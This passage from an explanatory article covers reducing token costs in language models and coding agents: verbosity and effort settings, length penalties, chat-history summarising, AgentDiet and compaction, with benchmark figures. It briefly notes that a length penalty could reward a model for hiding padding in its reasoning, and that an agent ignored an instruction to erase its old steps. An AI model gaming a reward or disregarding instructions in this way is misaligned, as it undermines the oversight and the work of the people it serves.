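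The Caveman tests are consistent with this finding. In relative terms, the average score in the JetBrains test was 4.6% lower with the prompt, and Cavaglione's agent solved 3.5% fewer tasks. Both gaps could be noise, but both are at least as large as the 3% loss that led Anthropic to withdraw its limit. Tests with fewer than 100 tasks are too small to rule out a loss of that size.

### Verbosity and effort settings

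Providers also offer settings that change how much a model writes. OpenAI's verbosity setting, for example, lets developers choose low, medium or high without rewriting the prompt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, low produces minimal prose, medium is the default, and high is best for audits, teaching and hand-offs.

The setting influences the amount of detail but doesn't enforce a limit. A developer can enforce one by capping the number of output tokens, but the model doesn't plan its answer around the cap, so a reply that reaches it is cut off. In one example, OpenAI combines a request for a summary of about 80 words with a cap of 120 tokens. Eighty words are about 107 tokens, so the cap cuts off the summary only if it runs more than about ten words over the requested length.

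Anthropic says its effort setting affects every token the model writes, including explanations, reasoning and tool calls, and that lower effort leads to fewer and terser tool calls. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at higher effort, the model reads more files, runs more tests and checks more of its work. At lower effort, it tends to ask the user for more context instead of using tokens to work something out.

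Peter Mühlbacher of FutureSearch warns developers that the effort setting in the Claude 4.6 models does more than limit reasoning. He says it also changes how thoroughly the models compare results and whether they follow instructions in the system prompt, while the settings for Gemini and OpenAI's models mainly limit how much the model thinks.

Lowering effort can therefore save far more than trimming messages, but part of the saving comes from work the model no longer does. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, after users said they would rather have the more intelligent default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

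The best level also depends on the model. For developers who call the models directly, Anthropic now sets medium as the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and high for its other models.

### Structured output

A developer can also remove filler by requiring the answer in a fixed form, such as a set of named fields. The software that runs the model can enforce the form by blocking any token that would break it, so the model can't add a greeting or an offer of help outside the fields. The agent in the invoice example could fill in fields for the cause, the change, the test results and any remaining problems. The sentences with that information made up 55 words of the earlier 140-word report.

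The form's fields determine what the model can report. Without a field for remaining problems, the agent would have nowhere to put its warning that reports.py probably had the same fault. If that field were required, the agent might invent a generic caveat when it had nothing to report.

The order of the fields in a form also matters. If the verdict comes before the explanation, the model writes the explanation too late to improve the verdict. A model that reasons before it fills in the form avoids most of this problem.

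### Training with a length penalty

Training can make a model briefer without an instruction in every call. The simplest method is a penalty like those in the multi-turn rewards described earlier, but with a fixed cost for every token:

R′ = R − λL

R is the original reward, L is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty per token. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and λ is 0.0001. An extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduce the reward by 0.1, so training favours them only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. If they raise it by five points, the model learns to leave them out and becomes less accurate. The same penalty also removes 1,000 tokens of filler, as the developer intended.

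A developer could apply the penalty only to visible messages. That would protect useful reasoning, but it would also reward the model for moving its padding into the reasoning, which many providers now keep in context from turn to turn.

A well-designed length correction can shorten a model's answers without making them worse. In the Qwen3-8B experiment described earlier, training with a length correction produced answers about half as long as those from standard training, without lowering the score. But that result comes from a chat benchmark, where much of the extra length seems to have been unnecessary. It may not hold for long agent runs, where the model needs to remember what it has tried.

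Anthropic says it made Opus 4.7 less wordy through training, prompting and changes to how Claude Code displays reasoning, but it doesn't report how much each one saved. A developer who finds the model too terse can't undo the training by deleting a line from the system prompt, as they could with a prompt instruction.

### What do readers lose?

Benchmarks for coding agents usually check whether the program works. They give no credit for an explanation that helps someone review the change, so an instruction to write less can remove every explanation without lowering the score.

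In one of Cavaglione's examples, both versions of the agent produced a 13-line fix, but the normal agent wrote 20 passages of narration and the Caveman agent wrote two. He recommends the Caveman prompt for companies that run thousands of automated jobs a day, where a 12% lower bill is worthwhile. He wouldn't use it as a single user, because the saving is small and the narration helps him see why the model is doing what it does.

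The code often can't replace that explanation. Both versions solved the same 79 tasks, but they produced identical changes in only three. Most bugs in the test evidently had several workable fixes, and a reviewer who sees only the code has to guess why the agent chose the one it did. Some providers also hide the model's reasoning, so its visible messages may be the only readable account of its choices. That account isn't always accurate, but without it the reviewer has nothing to check against the code.

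An agent that works unattended may have no reader while it runs, but someone may need its record after a failure. Detailed explanations are more useful in that record, or in a hand-off to another team, than in a chat where the user can ask for them. OpenAI's advice to use high verbosity for audits and hand-offs fits this.

Keeping a warranted caveat costs little. The agent's warning about reports.py is 18 words long, or about 24 tokens. On Claude Opus 5.5, writing it and rereading it from the cache in 100 later calls would cost about a tenth of a cent. Without the warning, a known fault could remain in the accounts.

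Generic caveats make real warnings harder to notice. Suppose one reply in ten contains a serious problem. If every reply carries a warning, the chance of a problem after a warning is still 10%, so the reader learns nothing from it. If the model warns in 90% of the replies with a problem and only 10% of those without one, that chance rises to 50%. Deleting needless caveats makes the remaining ones more useful, provided the model can tell which are needed.

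Telling a model to be brief doesn't make it able to write less without doing worse. A developer can reduce the risk that it omits important information by specifying what it must include, such as failed tests, unverified assumptions and unfinished work, and by checking the shorter replies for those items as well as for correct code.

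## What can be removed from the history without loss?

The program that runs a conversation can show the reader a model's full reply and send the model a shorter version in later calls. It can delete old text, summarise it or leave out whole exchanges. In most tests, removing a large part of the history changed the quality of later work by only a few percentage points, although the drop was much larger for some tasks and models. In agent runs, most of the removable text is tool results and code. Editing a cached history can cost more than it saves.

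### Old replies in a chat

Huang and colleagues, who measured context pollution, also tested how much of a chat a model needs. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten turns and had four models answer the users' messages with different versions of the history. The models were Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 compared each reply with one written from the full history. The table shows how many of the four models gave comparable replies with each version.

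| Sent along with the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 | 4 |
| The previous exchange only | 3 | 4 |
| All user messages, no replies | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the model's replies with summaries worked best and often beat keeping the full history. Using summaries and keeping only the previous exchange each took about an eighth of the context. Summarizing or removing the replies changes only the model's text, while keeping only the previous exchange also discards the user's older messages.

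Replacing old replies with summaries also made the new replies about 25% shorter, and some were more relevant. In one conversation, the model's first reply contained about 36,000 characters, much of it code for splitting a table of texts into segments. The user later asked for a small test function. With the full history, the model wrote 21,174 characters that reworked the old code and never supplied the function. When a one-sentence summary replaced the old reply, the model wrote the function in a reply of 5,065 characters.

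A shorter history counted as "comparable" even if it did worse, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was no more than ten percentage points. The verdicts also came from a language model, although one of the researchers checked 80 and agreed with 74 on quality. The table therefore suggests that shorter histories usually do little harm, but it doesn't rule out some harm.

### Which messages depend on an old reply?

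Many messages in the middle of a chat don't depend on anything before them. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 sort users' later messages into three groups. It classed 36.4% as new, self-contained requests, such as "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film", 30.5% as follow-ups with specific feedback, such as to use Python instead of Java, and 33.1% as follow-ups without specific feedback, such as "Reflect on your response". For GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B, removing the assistant's earlier replies from the history made little difference to the quality of answers to new requests but lowered it for follow-ups.

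Even a follow-up may need only the user's side of the conversation. In one chat, the user asked for a plan for a set of storage drives, then rejected parts of the plan and listed new requirements. A model could write a new plan from those two messages. But in another chat, the user asked for citations in a text and later wrote "The second one is not working." Only the old reply shows which reference came second.

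Huang and colleagues trained a filter to decide at each turn whether to keep the old replies. From features such as the conversation's length and the meaning of the new message, it estimates P, the probability that the judge would prefer a reply written with the full history. It keeps the replies if

P − λ · l/l̄ ≥ τ

where l is the number of tokens in the earlier replies, l̄ is the average of that number across all turns, λ sets the penalty for length and τ is the threshold. Suppose λ is 0.1, τ is 0.25 and P is 0.5. The filter keeps a history of twice the average length, because 0.5 − 0.2 is above the threshold, but drops one of four times the average length.

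With GPT-5.2, the filter kept over 99% of the full history's performance while using 87% of the tokens, a much smaller saving than the summaries achieved. The filter was also weak, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.61 in cross-validation. In a separate comparison across all four models, it saved 38% to 49% of the tokens, and its replies matched or beat the full-history replies on 88% to 93% of turns.

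### Condensing a chat in the background

*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which shortens both sides of the conversation. A second model condenses four exchanges at a time into one short exchange while the user and the main model continue with the fifth turn, so the user doesn't have to wait. The condensed version replaces the original from the sixth turn. The average published chat has fewer than five turns, so it would end before the replacement.

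The system cut the history by up to 72% in ten-turn chats, and by an average of 41% across the datasets where it condensed anything. The next table gives results for four of the ten datasets. The first three are sharded tasks, and the last tests whether the model can recall earlier parts of the conversation.

| Task | Score, full history | Score, condensed | Tokens, full history | Tokens, condensed |
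| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Maths | 83.5% | 84.8% | 1,260 | 354 |
| Code | 74.7% | 77.3% | 539 | 272 |
| Tool calls | 81.1% | 86.8% | 165 | 124 |
| Recall | 94.2% | 92.2% | 1,258 | 562 |

Across all ten datasets, the difference in performance was not statistically significant. The token counts exclude the second model's tokens, but Singh and colleagues report that the total with them included was still lower in longer conversations.

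The system also leaves a stretch of conversation uncondensed if the user has supplied more than 1,000 tokens and the model's replies share many new words, since that suggests the model keeps returning to the same material. When the researchers switched this rule off, scores fell from 0.18 to 0.09 on a captioning task and from 0.13 to 0.08 on summarising a set of documents. The saving of up to 72% therefore comes only from conversations that the rule allowed the system to condense.

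A plain instruction to summarise did worse than the full system. The summaries often left out the user's instructions, so the researchers gave the second model worked examples showing when to keep a message word for word.

### What can go from an agent's history?

An agent's history contains a different mix of text. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, measured runs of Trae Agent, an open-source coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified. The average run took 40 steps and contained 48,400 tokens:

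- 30,400 tokens of tool results
- 11,900 tokens in the arguments of tool calls, such as commands and edits
- 1,800 tokens of other text from the agent
- 4,400 tokens of instructions

Greetings, announcements and recaps would fall mainly in the 1,800 tokens, less than 4% of the total.

The researchers read 100 runs and found three kinds of waste. Useless text, such as a list of hundreds of passing tests, never mattered to the task. Redundant text repeats something else in the history. For instance, when Trae Agent changes a file, it writes out the old lines, which it has already read, and the new lines, which the tool then returns. Expired text, such as the contents of files that the agent opened and ruled out while looking for a bug, was useful only for a while.

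AgentDiet uses a separate, cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, to remove waste from an agent's history. Its developers first gave the agent a tool for erasing its own old steps, but the agent often ignored the tool and kept working on the bug, even when told only to erase. After each step, AgentDiet checks the step from two steps earlier. If that step is longer than 500 tokens, GPT-5 mini rewrites it without the waste, and the system uses the new version if it saves more than 500 tokens. In one case, this reduced a test report from 1,995 tokens to 259 and kept the only failing test.

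AgentDiet was tested on 200 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on 300 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers seven other programming languages. The costs below are averages per task and include the cost of running GPT-5 mini.

| Benchmark and agent model | Cost before | Cost after | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Verified, Claude 4 Sonnet | $0.535 | $0.422 | 64.5% | 66.5% |
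| Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.385 | $0.285 | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet | $1.277 | $0.933 | 40.0% | 39.0% |
| Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.701 | $0.449 | 21.7% | 22.7% |

AgentDiet cut input tokens by 40% to 60% and costs by 21% to 36%. Part of the largest saving came from Gemini getting stuck less often on Multi-SWE-bench Flash, where it had often repeated invalid tool calls when its history grew long. The number of runs that hit the 100-step limit fell from 66 to 26.

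Much cruder deletion also worked surprisingly well. Xiao and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with two simple rules on the same long steps while choosing settings on the first 100 tasks.

| What the system removed | Tasks solved | Average steps | Cost relative to full history |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Nothing | 65 | 39.7 | 1.00 |
| Waste chosen by GPT-5 mini | 65 | 38.9 | 0.78 |
| A random 75% | 64 | 45.0 | 0.79 |
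| Everything | 58 | 45.4 | 0.66 |

Random deletion cost about as much as GPT-5 mini and solved only one task fewer. The agent could usually recover the missing information by calling tools again, which explains the extra steps. The results suggest that an agent needs little of the text in its old, long steps, and that careful selection mostly saves it from looking things up again. The two simple rules were tested only on these 100 tasks, not on the larger benchmarks.

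AgentDiet can remove the agent's own text as well as tool results, but the published figures don't separate the two. It probably removes little conversational filler, because tool results are the largest part of these runs and it leaves short steps untouched. For example, a 40-token announcement before a short command would remain in the history.

### Hiding tool results or summarising them

Some methods keep everything the agent wrote and hide only what its tools returned. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested one that, according to Xiao and colleagues, deletes each tool result after ten steps. The agent can still see what it did and why, and can rerun a command if it needs the result again. According to the full title of *The Complexity Trap*, this simple approach was as efficient as having a language model summarise the history.

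Xiao and colleagues, who developed a competing method, disagree. They compare hiding tool results to their own rule that removed everything, which solved 58 tasks instead of 65 and needed 14% more steps. But that rule also deleted the agent's messages and tool calls, and did so after two steps instead of ten. An agent that loses its record of what it tried is more likely to repeat itself, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of hiding tool results alone.

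Their other objection is that hiding an old tool result invalidates the cache for everything after it. In the invented run from earlier sections, each step adds 2,000 tokens, so a result that is ten steps old has about 20,000 tokens after it. If the harness hides one more result at every step, the server has to process those 20,000 tokens again each time. A harness can avoid most of this reprocessing by waiting and hiding many results at once.

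### When does deleting cached text pay?

Suppose a history contains 10,000 unneeded tokens followed by 50,000 useful ones, all of them cached, and a cached read costs a tenth of the normal input price. If the unneeded tokens are deleted, the server has to process the 50,000 useful ones again at full price, which adds the cost of 45,000 normal input tokens. Each later step saves the cost of 1,000 normal input tokens, so the deletion pays for itself after 45 steps.

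The number of steps needed to break even is

N = A · (w − r) / (D · r)

where D is the number of tokens deleted and A the number after them. The price of processing a token again is w and the price of a cached read is r, both as multiples of the normal input price. The next table repeats the example with the cache prices given earlier.

| Prices | One-time cost, in input tokens | Saving per step | Steps to break even |
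| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| w = 1, r = 1/10 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 45 |
| w = 1.25, r = 1/10 (GPT-6 Astra) | 57,500 | 1,000 | 58 |
| w = 1.25, r = 1/20 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 60,000 | 500 | 120 |
| w = 1.25, r = 1/40 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 61,250 | 250 | 245 |

The cheaper it is to read cached text, the less a developer saves by deleting it. At the lowest of these prices, few runs would last long enough for the savings alone to justify the deletion. A shorter history could still be worthwhile if it improves the answers or keeps the run within the context window.

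Filler is particularly expensive to remove late because it is scattered through the whole history. After 40 steps of the invented run, the agent has added 80,000 tokens, including 6,000 of filler. Cutting the filler would force the server to process almost all of the remaining 74,000 tokens again. If cached reads cost a tenth of the input price, this would add the cost of about 66,600 uncached input tokens and save the cost of 600 per step. It would take 111 steps to break even, and the run has only 40 left.

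Recent text is much cheaper to delete than older text. If only 2,000 tokens followed the 10,000 unneeded ones, the savings would cover the cost of the deletion in under two steps. This is why AgentDiet works just two steps behind the agent. It is even cheaper to trim a reply before the next call, because the provider hasn't yet charged for caching it. If the cache has expired while the user was away, the server must process the whole history again, so any cut saves money immediately.

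### Compaction

With compaction, the harness replaces the whole history with a short summary of where the task stands. The server then has little text to reprocess, so compaction can pay for itself quickly. Suppose a model turns 36,000 cached tokens into 2,000 tokens of notes, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and cached reads cost a tenth as much. Reading the history costs the equivalent of 3,600 input tokens, writing the notes costs 10,000, and reading them into the new context costs 2,000. Each later step saves 3,400, so compaction pays for itself in five steps. If the agent then has to reread a 10,000-token file that the notes left out, breaking even takes eleven steps.

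Belcak and colleagues tested compaction with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks. When the history reached a threshold, the harness prompted the model to stop and write notes, then started a new conversation containing only the instructions, the task and the notes. This removed the model's messages, tool calls and tool results.

The researchers tried three or four context limits on each benchmark, for a total of 22 settings per model. Compared with keeping the full history, the change in score ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus and from −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT. The largest gain, 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench, amounts to only five tasks out of 89. Some of their comparisons use the best setting for each benchmark, which they could identify only after seeing the results. A developer who has to choose a limit in advance can't count on the best result.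 On SWE-bench Verified, Opus scored 70.0% with the full history, 74.8% with a limit of 24,000 tokens, and 68.8% with a limit of 16,000.

Compaction also happened less often under the looser limits. At 48,000 tokens, at least half the runs on each benchmark that used this limit never reached the threshold. At 16,000 tokens, the typical run on those benchmarks compacted its history once or twice. The next table gives scores at the 16,000-token limit, the only one used on all six benchmarks.

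| Benchmark | Opus, full history | Opus, 16,000 limit | GPT, full history | GPT, 16,000 limit |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.3% | 64.3% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 48.3% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| FRAMES (questions about several articles) | 81.0% | 79.6% | 90.2% | 87.1% |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 62.0% | 61.5% | 39.5% | 39.0% |
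| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 79.3% | 79.3% | 73.9% | 74.5% |

Eight of the twelve scores fell, three rose and one stayed the same. On average, Opus lost 0.7 points and GPT lost 1.1. Most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but together they look more like a small loss than a gain.

#### Are the savings real?

Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction made the long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper. The estimate assumes that a provider would charge less per token if customers kept their contexts short, with prices falling to a fifth of the current level at 16,000 tokens. They based this assumption on their tests of three open-weight models, described earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI list no such discount.

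At list prices, the savings were much smaller or absent. The 8.8-fold figure comes from Opus on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the list-price cost fell by less than a factor of two, from $327 to $185. The assumed discount accounts for the remaining factor of five. Of the 22 settings, the list-price cost fell in 15 for Opus but in only one for GPT.

Compaction with a limit of 16,000 tokens raised the total cost of GPT's runs on SWE-bench Verified from $168 to $203. Cached input fell by more than half, which saved about $22. But the model wrote 5.3 million output tokens instead of 3.1 million, which added $44, and new input added another $13. Without compaction, GPT's runs were typically only about 18,000 tokens long, so there was little rereading to save.

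A company that runs its own models could come closer to the estimated savings, but a customer who pays per token should calculate the cost from their own logs first.

#### A model too wordy for its notes

Compaction also depends on the model leaving itself enough room to work. Belcak and colleagues tested five open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, and all of them scored lower at the 16,000-token limit than with the full history. MiniMax M2.7 fell from 72.6% to 67.8%, but Qwen 3 Coder Next collapsed:

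- 53.0% with the full history
- 49.2% with a limit of 48,000 tokens
- 40.4% with 32,000
- 3.6% with 16,000

The researchers attribute the collapse mostly to the model's verbosity. Its output filled so much of each short context that the model made little progress before the next compaction. On Terminal-Bench, the same model did about as well at 16,000 tokens as with its full history (30.3% and 29.2%), so the problem depends on the task. Here, though, wordy output seems to have caused the failure directly. Developers who use small contexts need a model that can finish a useful piece of work within them.

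### One action at a time

Belcak and colleagues took compaction to its limit by starting a new conversation after every action. The model received the task and its current notes, ran one command, and used the result to rewrite the notes for the next conversation. The largest context in a typical run was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Opus, full history | Opus, one action | GPT, full history | GPT, one action |
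| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 51.8% | 87.6% | 84.3% |

These results are strong evidence that coding agents don't need a transcript of their earlier steps if they keep good notes. GPT's scores fell by two to three points, and three points on Terminal-Bench is only three tasks.

The method may not be cheap, because the model has to rewrite its notes at every step. At current prices for these two models, writing 1,000 tokens of notes costs as much as rereading 50,000 tokens from the cache. If a run's history never grows that long, keeping all of it could cost less.

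#### What belongs in the notes?

Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries worked poorly as notes because models tend to give every fact equal weight and to overemphasise whatever the history repeats, even if it no longer matters. A recap in every step could therefore distort the summary as well as lengthen it.

The notes that worked best focused on the remaining work. They contained the task in nearly its original words, the agent's current and planned steps, the conditions for finishing, and the facts needed to meet them. The prompts for coding tasks also required exact file paths, test results and a list of failed approaches. In the invoice example, such notes would need little from the agent's report beyond its three useful sentences.

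### How removal goes wrong

Any fixed-length summary eventually loses details. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin many times and later has to report the result of one particular toss. Compacting the history repeatedly makes the loss worse, because each new summary starts from an earlier, incomplete one.

Users are likely to notice such losses before they show up in benchmarks. Belcak and colleagues say that when people work alongside a coding agent, compaction can remove preferences the user stated earlier. A benchmark that gives the agent one task and runs the finished code won't reveal this, because the agent may solve the task without a detail that it needs later, when the user asks for a change.

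Summaries can also make an error permanent. In the earlier case, the agent wrongly reports that reports.py is free of the fault. As long as the search result from step 1 is in the history, the agent may find the second copy of the calculation in a later step. If compaction keeps the conclusion and deletes the search result, the agent has a false statement and no evidence against it. The summaries that helped so much in Şenol's 100-turn conversations avoided this risk because a separate program calculated them correctly. Belcak and colleagues prompt the model to separate verified facts from assumptions, which helps only if the model can tell them apart.

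A third problem arises when the user refers to something the program has deleted from the history. If the list of references is gone and the user writes "The second one is not working", the model has to ask which one or guess. Deleted drafts can cause similar trouble, and may have done so in Li and colleagues' programming tasks.

A program can reduce these risks by storing the original text outside the context window, where the model can search it. Belcak and colleagues tested this kind of search on long documents, but not on agents' own histories. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Opus scored 67.6% on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long texts, compared with 68.0% when given the full documents. On another set of document questions, its score rose from 65% to 84%.

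Huang and colleagues suggest a similar design for chats, in which the model receives a short summary of each old reply and the program loads the full text when a message requires it. Each summary must contain enough detail to identify the right reply. With the summary "supplied five references", the model would find the broken reference, but with "helped with an essay" it might not.
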